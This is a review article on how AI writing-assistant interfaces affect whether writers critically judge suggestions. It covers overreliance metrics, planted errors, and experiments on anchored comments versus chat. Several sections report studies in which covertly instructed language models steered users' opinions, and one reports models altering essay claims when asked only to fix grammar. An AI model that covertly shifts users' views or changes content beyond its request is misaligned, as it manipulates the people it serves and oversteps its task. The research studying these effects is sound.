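# AI writing feedback and critical engagement: how interface design affects what writers accept

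## Passive acceptance and critical engagement, and how they are measured

AI writing assistants comment on a draft, propose edits or rewrite parts of it. Most run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text. Suppose a student gives an assistant a two-page research proposal, and it returns eight suggestions with a button below them that applies them all. One suggestion fixes an ambiguous sentence, and another adds a supporting study that does not exist. The student can press the button and hand in the result a minute later, or read each suggestion and decide whether to accept it. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes a similar layout as typical of commercial assistants, with a long itemised list followed by a single question asking whether to apply everything.

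Passive acceptance means taking an AI suggestion without judging whether it is right or suits the text. Critical engagement means judging the suggestion against one's own aims and knowledge before accepting, changing or rejecting it. Both terms describe how a writer reaches a decision, while overreliance and underreliance describe the outcome. A writer overrelies by accepting AI output that is wrong or unsuitable, and underrelies by rejecting output that is right and useful.

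How carefully a student evaluates suggestions does not determine whether they accept the right ones. A student who accepts eight good suggestions without evaluating them has been passive, but the draft is no worse for it. A student can also think hard about a suggestion that cites a nonexistent study, find it plausible and keep it, which is overreliance despite critical engagement.

Overreliance is also a behavior rather than a feeling. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish it from trust for this reason, since a person in a hurry may rely on a tool without trusting it much. Underreliance gets less attention, but it is an error too. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, while wrong AI advice misled them in 1.7% of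 the cases where they had started out right.

### Where the suggestion appears

How much work it takes to use one suggestion and leave another depends partly on where the tool puts it.

An inline suggestion is AI text that appears inside the draft for the writer to accept. It may be a few words that finish a sentence or a rewrite of a whole paragraph. Choosing is easy when each change has its own accept and reject controls. It is harder when a rewritten passage mixes a good correction with a bad one, because the writer has to accept the whole passage and undo part of it.

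An anchored comment is attached to the exact words it concerns, like a margin comment in a word processor. The writer reads it beside those words and can act on one comment while ignoring another. The writer must still compose the change unless the comment includes replacement wording.

In a chat interface, the AI answers requests about the draft in a separate window. To use one suggestion from a reply, the writer has to find the right place in the draft, work out which words to change, and type or copy in only those changes. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compares a chat window with anchored comments and gives the example of a request to find verb-tense disagreements. The reply may list the problems without linking them to sentences, so the writer has to search for each one. If the reply contains a complete rewritten essay, pasting all of it is easier than picking out individual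 changes.

Real products do not fit these distinctions neatly. As Lou and colleagues described them in 2025, ChatGPT's Canvas let writers select a passage and ask for suggestions, so writers had to find the weak passages themselves. Grammarly marked problems on its own, but mostly in grammar and spelling.

### Why writers accept everything

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the habit of letting an automated cue replace one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the student keeps the nonexistent study. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the student might hand in a proposal that contradicts itself because none of the eight suggestions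 mentioned the contradiction. Any measure that only counts accepted and rejected suggestions will miss omission errors.

The bias can be large, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

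Radiologists choosing a category are doing a rather different task from students revising prose, and much of the evidence about writers is self-reported. Tao and colleagues cite a study of 156 Pakistani students in which 35% reported accepting AI suggestions for academic writing without critically evaluating them.

Students may also accept every suggestion to save effort, even if they have no bias toward the AI. A student with eight suggestions can accept them all with one click, but choosing among them takes eight judgments and perhaps eight clicks. If the student has a deadline and expects most of the suggestions to be good, they may reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the effort. If this explanation is right, the stakes should matter, and there is some evidence that they do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice,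 reports that people overrely less when a correct answer is worth much more to them than the effort saved. As an example, the review contrasts an email to one's boss with judging the sentiment of a tweet.

If writers accept suggestions passively mainly because choosing among them takes effort, giving each suggestion its own button should help a good deal. But if they defer to the tool regardless of the effort involved, the added buttons will mostly just give them more to click.

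### Acceptance rates and discrimination

The acceptance rate, the share of all suggestions that a writer takes, is the easiest number to get from a tool's logs. It cannot measure overreliance, because overreliance depends on which suggestions were wrong. A writer who accepts six of eight suggestions has accepted too few if all eight were sound and too many if four were flawed, but the acceptance rate is 75% in both cases. Raees and Papangelis criticize two common measures in decision experiments for the same reason. How often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer are both counted without regard to whether the AI was right.

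To get further, researchers need to know in advance which suggestions deserve rejection. The usual way is to plant errors. A planted error is a flaw that researchers put into AI output on purpose, to see who notices it. They can then calculate discrimination, the share of sound suggestions accepted minus the share of flawed suggestions accepted:

**Discrimination = (sound accepted ÷ sound offered) − (flawed accepted ÷ flawed offered)**

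A score of 1 means the writer accepted every sound suggestion and no flawed ones. A score of 0 means the writer accepted sound and flawed suggestions at the same rate, which includes accepting everything or rejecting everything. A negative score means the writer accepted flawed suggestions at a higher rate than sound ones.

Here are three invented writers, each with four sound and four flawed suggestions:

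| Writer | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | Acceptance rate | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.5 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 25% | 0.50 − 0.00 = 0.5 |

A and B look identical in the logs, but only A's choices depended on the quality of the suggestions. A and C have the same discrimination score, even though A accepted two flawed suggestions and C rejected two sound ones. Because the score hides this difference, studies need to report the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions alongside it.

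One person's score on eight suggestions also means little. A writer who picked six of the eight at random would match A's result 6 times in 28, or about 21% of the time. Experiments therefore have to average over many people.

The score also does not capture people's reasons for their decisions. Tao and colleagues, who used planted errors in a classroom trial, point out that a student who rejects a flawed suggestion for a bad reason counts the same as one who identifies the flaw. Some prose is also neither wholly sound nor wholly flawed. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a model's output is often partly right, and that a user may adopt its general direction while doubting a particular claim.

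Decision experiments can also distinguish influence from agreement by asking for a person's answer before showing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The informative cases are those where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes: a person who was initially right can keep their answer or accept wrong advice, and a person who was initially wrong can accept correct advice or reject it. In revision, the original draft partly serves as this initial answer, since it records what the writer had before seeing any suggestions.

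### What the other measures record

Many studies of writing tools use no planted errors and measure something else. These measures are useful, but they don't capture how well writers distinguish good suggestions from bad ones.

One group of measures covers the size and location of edits. Lou and colleagues logged every copy and paste and saved the document every ten seconds, which gave them the number of words per paste and the percentage of the document that changed. Small edits confined to the problem suggest that the writer chose what to accept. But size is an imperfect sign of engagement, because deleting a single "not" can ruin an argument and a well-judged reorganisation may change half the page.

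Text similarity is a related measure. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about an O. Henry story and compared their answers with an AI suggestion. Word overlap, the proportion of distinct words common to both texts, averaged 0.108 for answers written with the suggestion in view and 0.093 for those written without it. The second number is the baseline, since any two texts about the same story will share words. Welzel and Vincent had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so taking from them wasn't necessarily a mistake. They therefore call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases with demonstrated harm.

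Questionnaires measure writers' sense of control over the revision and ownership of the text. Writers typically rate their agreement with statements such as "I am the main contributor to the content of this revision." These ratings matter because people care whether an essay feels like their own, but they cannot show that writers chose well, since a writer can feel fully in charge while approving a false claim.

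What people report and what they do can also differ. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a mostly nursing sample gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, measured this gap directly by comparing how much students thought ChatGPT had influenced them with how often their final answers matched its recommendations. The design is good, but the published figures are inconsistent. Students using ChatGPT without a reflection prompt matched it on 59% of all tasks and on 62.4% of the tasks where it was wrong. Because ChatGPT was correct about two-thirds of the time, those rates would limit the students' accuracy to about 51%, but Ren reports 72.4%.

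The standard measure of effort is NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. A high score does not distinguish effort spent weighing a suggestion from effort spent looking for the sentence it refers to. A low score may mean that the tool is well made or that the writer did not read the feedback. The ratings can also be noisy. Welzel and Vincent made fourteen workload comparisons between writing with and without AI and found one significant difference, about as many as chance would produce.

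All of these measures cover only the task itself. To find out whether a writer has learned anything, researchers have to take the AI away and test again later. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) presents this argument and cites a study in which students gave better peer feedback with AI assistance, but the improvement shrank once the assistance was removed. Later unaided writing is the right test of skill, but it does not show whether the suggestions accepted in the original session were any good.

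### Desirable difficulty

Some designs in this field add friction, which is any extra step or effort that an interface puts between a suggestion and its use. Interface designers usually try to remove effort, but the argument for adding it draws on memory research, where Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulty" in 1994 for added effort that improves learning.

*Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) explains desirable difficulties by distinguishing how well a person has learned something from how easily they can recall it now. In this theory, the more easily they can recall it, the less they gain from studying it again. Spacing out practice allows some forgetting, which worsens performance in the short run but improves retention in the long run. *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (Bjork, 2016) also counts having learners produce an answer,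 instead of showing it to them, as a desirable difficulty. By that logic, a comment that identifies a problem but leaves the writer to fix it could teach more than a finished rewrite.

Lou and colleagues describe the extra effort that their participants reported with anchored comments as a "desirable difficulty". That is a reasonable guess, but a difficulty is desirable only if it improves people's later writing, which they did not test.

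How effort feels is not enough to establish whether it helps. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) describes research in which students in active classes learned more than others but believed they had learned less. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with a tool that made people specify their goals and break the task into parts. Their writing improved compared with an ordinary chat interface, but they found the tool more effortful and less helpful.

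Effort is not good in itself. Bjork and Bjork stress that many difficulties are undesirable, and that a desirable one becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the knowledge or skill to meet it. A student who has never read the literature on a topic may examine an invented citation for a long time without getting closer to recognizing that it is fake.

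## Suggestions already written into the text

The student in the first example had finished a draft before the assistant commented on it. Autocomplete tools make suggestions earlier. When a writer pauses, a suggestion appears at the cursor, usually in grey, and the writer may not yet have decided what to say.

Errors are harder to define here. If the question is whether social media is good for society, neither answer is wrong in the way that an invented citation is. A suggestion is unsuitable if it leads people to say something they don't think. But many people have no settled view when they start, and their view may move toward the suggestions as they write. They can then check the finished text against their opinion and find that it fits. To detect this influence, researchers have to compare people who wrote with suggestions to people who wrote without them.

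### An assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, made this comparison with 1,506 people in the United States. Each person wrote at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Hidden instructions steered the model toward either praising or criticizing social media. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key. Everyone then answered an opinion survey, and 500 other people labelled the opinion in each sentence of the replies.

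People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The effect size d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was about 0.5 for the posts. Opinions in the survey moved less. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who used the favorable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19).

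Paid participants have a reason to accept suggestions and finish quickly, which explains part of the result. On a scale from −1 to 1, the opinions in posts written in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38, while those in posts that took four to six minutes still differed by 0.20. Most participants accepted little of the model's text. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took 11.5% whole from the model.

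Few of them noticed the slant. Among people whose views the assistant supported, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted.

A weakness of the attitude result is that Jakesch and colleagues had no reliable measure of people's opinions before the task. They did not ask beforehand because people might have felt bound by an answer they had already given. They asked afterwards what people had thought before the task, but the assistant had influenced those answers as well.

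### From forming ideas to judging them

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens during writing. The researchers had 19 people write on the same question with a similar assistant, either favorable or critical. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed the session on screen, stopped wherever a suggestion appeared or the writer responded to one, and asked what the writer had been thinking. The team also analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so the log results add detail to that experiment but do not independently confirm it.

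In traditional models of writing, writers start by searching their memory for what they know about the topic. In the interviews, suggestions often interrupted this search. People pause to think, and the tool showed a suggestion after a pause of about two seconds. One participant, a trained writer, said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This participant tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

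The logs fit this account. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues estimated that suggestions would have appeared for only 72 seconds during the control group's natural pauses. People with an assistant therefore paused for roughly 40 seconds longer, presumably to read and judge the suggestions.

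Once people had read a suggestion, they considered whether they agreed with it instead of what they thought about social media, which was much easier. "It takes more effort for me to come up with it myself", one participant explained. The sentence was also already in the text, and some participants took its good phrasing as a sign of expertise. As a result, participants judged suggestions quite leniently. One person accepted suggestions that "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say".

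Too many sentences pass this test. Most people would agree both that social media keeps distant friends in touch and that it spreads false information. A five-sentence post has room for only a few such points, so an assistant that keeps suggesting points on one side can produce a one-sided post even if the writer agrees with every sentence. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because "they weren't wrong".

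Two participants accepted suggestions passively, starting to press tab before they reached the end of the sentence, but the others read and judged each suggestion. To engage critically, however, writers need aims to judge a suggestion against, and these writers had often not formed any yet.

After accepting a suggestion, people shortened it, swapped in words they would normally use and added examples from their lives, but they usually kept its main idea. One said, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." Even rejected suggestions could set the topic, since some participants went on to argue against them. Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing.

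In the logs, the odds that a topic appeared in a person's post were 3.97 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it. When counting only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some of this link probably comes from the writer's topic influencing the suggestions, because a model continuing a sentence about addiction will tend to suggest more about addiction. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids that problem, and in that comparison posts also shifted toward the topics each assistant suggested most.

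The participants mostly felt in full control, and they could reject or rewrite anything the assistant suggested. One told an interviewer that the AI had not influenced the post because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". That is reasonable if influence means being made to accept a sentence, but the participants had no say in which ideas the assistant offered and could not see what they would have written alone. A few noticed changes once they watched the replay, and one concluded that the suggestions had drawn attention away from the benefits of social media.

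Nineteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Three participants mainly found the suggestions intrusive, and one of those noticed the slant and resisted it. The assistant was deliberately opinionated and offered suggestions at almost every pause, so ordinary autocomplete may steer people less.

### Attitude change and warnings

A larger follow-up fixed the main weakness of the 2023 experiment. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. In the second, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a biased assistant shifted in the direction of its bias,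 while the control group's did not change.

The first experiment tested whether the AI's arguments alone explained the shift in opinion. All 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. Some had autocomplete that favored testing, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided. Autocomplete moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with the control group, more than the list did. Encountering the arguments while writing seems to matter. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or the suggested points may come to mind more easily afterwards. Williams-Ceci's team did not design the experiments to tell these explanations apart.

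Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words, so counting accepted suggestions would miss any influence on them. Because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, this comparison is less reliable than the main one. But people who reject every suggestion are probably more likely than others to disagree with the assistant, which makes their shift toward its view more notable.

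In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither group's attitudes shifted any less. Scientific American, in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* (2026), quotes one of the researchers, Mor Naaman: "We told people before, and after, to be careful". Such warnings may do little for people who find the suggestions sensible. According to Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026), about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The experiments measured attitudes only shortly after writing, so it remains unclear how long the change lasts.

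Science News also reports that Naaman writes down his own thoughts before using AI. An experiment on generating ideas in *Timing Matters* (2025) provides some support for this habit. The ideas of people who used a language model from the start overlapped more with the model's than the ideas of people who first thought alone (d = 0.75). Those who started with the model also listed fewer supporting ideas (3.9 on average, compared with 5.6), though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

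### AI-written statements of the writer's opinion

But writing first doesn't guarantee that people will keep their own version. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models then used the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph to write its own version of the participant's opinion. Participants were told to edit this version until it reflected what they thought.

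Participants edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time. Most edits were slight, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the versions before and after, where 1 means identical. The researchers had planned to analyze how much people changed, but switched to whether they changed anything because edits were "much rarer and smaller than we had anticipated". In 63% of cases, participants preferred the AI paragraph to their own. They had already written their own, so saving effort cannot easily explain that choice.

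Leaving a paragraph alone can be reasonable. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph, and in some cases it may have. But people also seem to let through things they didn't want. More than 10,000 readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the writers of the AI-assisted ones as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Most participants said they would not want AI to make their politics look more extreme.

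Röttger and colleagues then tested warnings on a new group of 669 writers. Some had to acknowledge a notice, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, both before editing and before choosing a version. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred. Warnings were also ineffective in the autocomplete experiments, which measured attitude change and showed the notices further from the decision.

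Changing the AI's output worked better. In another experiment, the researchers generated several paragraphs and showed the writer the one that a model predicted would seem closest to the writer's own stance. That cut the added extremity by about 55%. It also made the paragraphs seem less confident and less clear, and writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A company that wants people to like its assistant may therefore have little reason to make this change.

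AI does not always push opinions toward the extremes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and the share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher with heavy AI use than without AI. This may differ from Röttger's result because Röttger's participants had always given the AI a stance. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also includes examples of models changing an essay's claims when asked only to correct its grammar. A writer who expects only grammar corrections has little reason to check whether the claims have changed.

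### Suggestions in the writer's own style

Some people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* rejected suggestions for not sounding like them. A tool can remove that reason by imitating the writer. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested this in *Who Owns the Text?* with 176 people, each of whom wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach" called Emma. The AI offered one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. Half of the participants supplied a sample of their earlier writing. A model extracted five features from each sample, such as tone and sentence structure, for the suggestions to follow.

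Across all participants, with and without style matching, accepted suggestions made up an average of 28 to 30% of the text in the AI-assisted drafts. Matching raised the AI's share by about five percentage points and participants' sense of ownership by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The ownership score averaged ratings of personal ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection to the text.

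Averaged over both groups, ownership was still 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the unaided email. Those gaps are hard to interpret because people may simply feel differently about emails and proposals. The evidence for the effect of matching is stronger because Zhang and colleagues assigned it at random. But only the matched group handed in a writing sample, which might itself have made them feel more invested in the result.

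With style matching, ownership ratings rose along with the AI's share of the text, which suggests that the ratings don't measure independence from the AI. People seem to judge whether a text is theirs partly by whether it sounds like them, and a tool can imitate how they sound. In reactive writing, people put the AI's ideas into their own words themselves. Style matching does some of this for them and removes a cue that might have made them stop and reconsider.

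More favorably, the matched suggestions may have been closer to what people would have written anyway, so that accepting more of them took away little independence. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether this was the case, because they had no record of what each person would have written alone. A study could test this by offering suggestions in the writer's style that contain claims the writer has already rejected. If people accepted more of these than of the same claims in a generic style, they would be feeling more ownership of the text while exercising less judgment over it.

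Perceived authenticity has a similar problem. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) cites research in which AI help reduced it least when writers were exploring ideas early on, but suggestions at that stage can have the most influence on what a text is about. A design that scores well on ownership or authenticity may therefore still leave much of the content to the AI.

### A panel that shows similarity

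If people cannot notice the AI's influence, an editor could show it to them. Welzel and Vincent built one in which writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars in a side panel show how similar the draft is to that text, updating as they write. Unlike the failed warnings about AI in general, this live feedback describes the writer's own text.

In their experiment with the O. Henry story, which came before the panel, they measured similarity in structure, meaning and sentiment as well as word overlap. The measure for structure labels each word with its part of speech and turns each text into a list of weighted word-and-grammar terms. The measure for meaning uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers. Both then compare the two lists, a and b, with the same formula:

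**Cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)**

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and it falls as their directions diverge. The sentiment measure shows whether the texts are positive, negative or neutral in the same places.

The 47 participants each did one task with an AI suggestion and one without. In the analysis task, which asked whether a character had acted wisely, the AI suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, which asked for a new version of the final scene, it was only an outline. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from writing without AI:

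| Similarity to the AI text | Analysis, no AI | Analysis, full answer | Creative, no AI | Creative, outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap | 0.104 | 0.128* | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061* | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147* | 0.011 | 0.036* |

People used more of the complete answer than of the outline in their writing. This doesn't show that outlines preserve independence, because the tasks also differed, and people inventing a scene might borrow less from any kind of suggestion. An outline also contains few sentences to copy, so someone could follow all five of its steps and still score low for borrowing.

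Meaning was the only measure that did not rise significantly in either task. Its scores were already fairly high without AI, which left less room for a visible difference. This is still a problem for the panel, because in reactive writing AI mainly influences the ideas. The bars for wording and structure could fall when a writer rewords every sentence but keeps every argument.

The participants were more aware of influence than those in the autocomplete studies. After writing with a suggestion, 28 of the 47 said they would have done the task differently without it. Welzel and Vincent asked about this directly, and people may find it easier to imagine a different text than to admit that an AI influenced them. The suggestion also appeared in its own box beside the editor, which made it easier to tell apart from their own writing.

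Only four students tried the panel, thinking aloud while they wrote three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. The study had no comparison group writing without the panel and did not assess whether the students chose better suggestions. Several said that the panel made them more aware of what they were taking. One saw a bar jump after pasting in AI text, and another worked to make the bars "go lower, like down, down". But a third said of the AI, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel."

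## Comments attached to passages compared with a chat window

The similarity panel shows borrowing only after the writer has pasted in AI text. An editor can also make pasting a whole rewrite less convenient by changing how it presents feedback. Lou and colleagues tried this with AnchoredAI, a Microsoft Word add-in that puts feedback from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in margin comments. The writer types a request about the whole document, and comments appear beside the passages they concern.

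### How AnchoredAI places its comments

A model commenting on a draft sometimes misquotes it or refers to a sentence that isn't there. To catch these errors, the AnchoredAI add-in requires the model to return each comment in a fixed format, along with the words it concerns, copied exactly from the draft. The add-in searches the draft for those words, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and discards the comment if it doesn't find them.

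Even an exact quotation may match several places in a draft. If the model comments on the word "effect" in a student's proposal and the word appears nine times, the model also has to supply some of the surrounding text. The add-in widens the context from the word to its sentence, then to the paragraph, then to larger sections if necessary, until only one place matches. It also sends this wider context back to the model, which can adjust the comment to fit.

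The draft changes as the writer works, so comments can go out of date. With each new request, the add-in compares the draft with the previous version and shows the model what has changed and what it has already commented on. Writers can also reply to a comment, for example to ask whether a sentence they rephrased as the AI suggested is now better. The add-in then sends the model the changed text near the comment, the whole current draft and the earlier conversation. The model can confirm that the problem is fixed, update its advice or withdraw it.

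These checks establish that a comment is in the right place, but the comment may still be wrong. A comment that recommends a nonexistent study passes every check if it quotes the student's sentence correctly. The add-in can also discard good advice because the model misquoted the passage. Some problems, such as a missing counterargument, have no words to quote, so the comment has to go on a nearby sentence. Lou and colleagues found that their prototype often attached comments to very short passages when a sentence or paragraph might have worked better.

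### The experiment

Lou and colleagues compared AnchoredAI with a chat window in the same Word add-in. Twenty-two university students each used both interfaces, revising four sample essays from the ACT, an American college admissions test. All four essays had the same middling score, with basic organization and noticeable problems in grammar, word choice and style. With each interface, students had eight minutes to make local edits to one essay's grammar, word choice and style, and eight minutes to make global edits to another's argument, paragraph flow and coherence. The researchers randomized which interface came first and varied which essays went with which interface.

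The researchers switched off replies and student-started comments so that the comments would not become a second chat window. The experiment therefore tested only comments that the AI placed after a request about the whole essay, not how well the add-in continues a conversation after edits.

In local edits, students pasted an average of 199 words at a time with chat and 35 with comments (d = 1.55). They changed 22.5% of the document with chat and 6.8% with comments (d = 0.87). In global edits, students again pasted more words at a time with chat (186, compared with 69), but the share of the document they changed did not differ significantly (d = 0.21). The number of pastes did not differ significantly in either task.

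One student read over the chat window's revision, decided it looked good, and "kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay". With comments, the same student had to think about each change because the suggestions came a little at a time. Another student found the chat window's "mass edit" hard to follow but could see what each comment referred to.

Lou and colleagues conclude that chat has a "splatter" effect in local edits, changing nearby text that didn't need changing. Reorganizing an essay requires broad changes anyway, which would explain why the difference disappeared in global edits. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check which changes were necessary. The essays had plenty of faults, so changing 22.5% of the text may not have been excessive.

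The result for global edits is also less certain than it seems. With 22 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size (d) was about 0.6 or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller advantage for comments. Lou and colleagues recommend comments for precise work and chat for broad changes or brainstorming. That may be good advice, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

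After finishing both tasks with an interface, students rated their agreement with five statements about their role in the revision and completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences:

| Average rating | Chat | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I was the main contributor | 2.3 | 4.0* |
| I made substantial contributions | 2.9 | 3.9* |
| I was responsible for at least part of the text | 3.0 | 4.0 |
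| I was in control of the revision | 3.5 | 4.1* |
| My name should appear as reviewer | 3.0 | 4.0* |
| Mental demand | 51.8 | 80.7* |
| Physical demand | 25.5 | 50.7* |
| Effort | 41.4 | 73.0* |

The biggest gap in the first five rows is for being the main contributor. This rating is accurate to some extent, since a student who types a correction has contributed more than one who pastes in a rewritten essay. The gap for control is much smaller. Even students who paste a complete rewrite have decided to do so, and they may reasonably feel in charge. The students were also revising essays they hadn't written, so the ratings describe ownership of a revision and may not carry over to writing that students care about.

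### Position, length and content

The two interfaces differed in how much text they gave students as well as where it appeared. With chat, students sent 2.7 requests per task and received replies averaging 302 words. With comments, they sent 1.9 requests per task and received 14.5 comments averaging 29 words each. Pasting an entire comment would therefore insert about a tenth as much text as pasting an entire chat reply.

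Pastes were no shorter with comments than with chat, relative to the length of the feedback. The average paste in local edits was about two-thirds as long as the average chat reply, but slightly longer than the average comment. Some students may have pasted whole comments with little thought, and their edits would still look small and targeted in the logs.

The content of the feedback probably differed too. One student liked the comments because the AI "suggests what to do—it doesn't tell you what to write". But an AI can also give that kind of advice in a chat window, and a margin comment can contain a finished rewrite. To separate the effect of placement from that of content, researchers would need to show both short advice and full rewrites in both places.

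*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025) came closer to holding the content constant, although it studied reading and not revision. In the first experiment, 26 people read documents of about 500 words and asked an AI three questions about each. They typed the questions either in a chat panel or in a note attached to words they had selected, and the same model answered both. Seventeen people ranked the notes first. Notes made it easier to ask about a passage, since people could select it and refer to it as "this". But the two interfaces did not differ significantly in ownership, workload, reading time or scores on a comprehension test two hours later.

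Joshi and Vogel studied readers, who have no draft of their own to protect, and their experiment was small enough that it could have missed modest differences. But Lou and colleagues found large differences. If attaching feedback to a passage were enough to produce differences that large, Joshi and Vogel's ratings would probably have shown some sign of the effect.

Lou and colleagues suggest another explanation, that comments divide a revision into small decisions and make the writer pause at each one. Separate decisions don't seem to be enough on their own. In the classroom trial by Tao and colleagues, about three in ten students accepted all eight suggestions, whether they decided on each one separately or had an accept-all option. But students in that trial accepted changes with a click and the AI then rewrote the draft, whereas students using AnchoredAI had to type or paste in each change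 themselves. Having to do this may have prompted the AnchoredAI students to think about each change.

Newer tools can take over that work. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude in Word can go through a document's comments one by one, edit the passage each is attached to and reply with a note about what it did. One of the example prompts is "Work through my open comments." In an April 2026 post about Copilot in Word, Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to summarize all unresolved comments and tracked changes at the top of the document. The comments in these tools are still attached to passages, but a single instruction can now cover all of them. Anthropic tells users to review every edit before accepting it, but that again depends on the writer's willingness to check.

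### Quality, overreliance and effort

Lou and colleagues conclude that comments attached to passages can reduce overreliance without making the revisions worse, but they did not test either claim directly. They planted no errors in the feedback and did not record which suggestions were unsuitable, so they could not measure overreliance or how well writers told good suggestions from bad ones. Shorter pastes are not evidence of less overreliance, since even 35 pasted words can contain an invented fact.

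In their conclusion, the researchers call revision quality "comparable" across the two interfaces, but their findings include no scores for the revised essays. The only related result is that students' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. An independent rater could have scored the revisions on the ACT rubric already used for the originals. The researchers had also chosen essays with similar numbers and types of errors, so they could have counted the remaining errors.

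That count would also have helped show whether comments lead to more omission errors. Comments draw attention to the passages the AI has marked, and a writer with eight minutes may not read the others closely. Chat may be no better, since someone who pastes in a complete rewrite might not read the essay closely either. The students did have time to consider the comments briefly. They spent an average of 456 seconds on a local task, or about half a minute per comment, including the time it took to read the essay.

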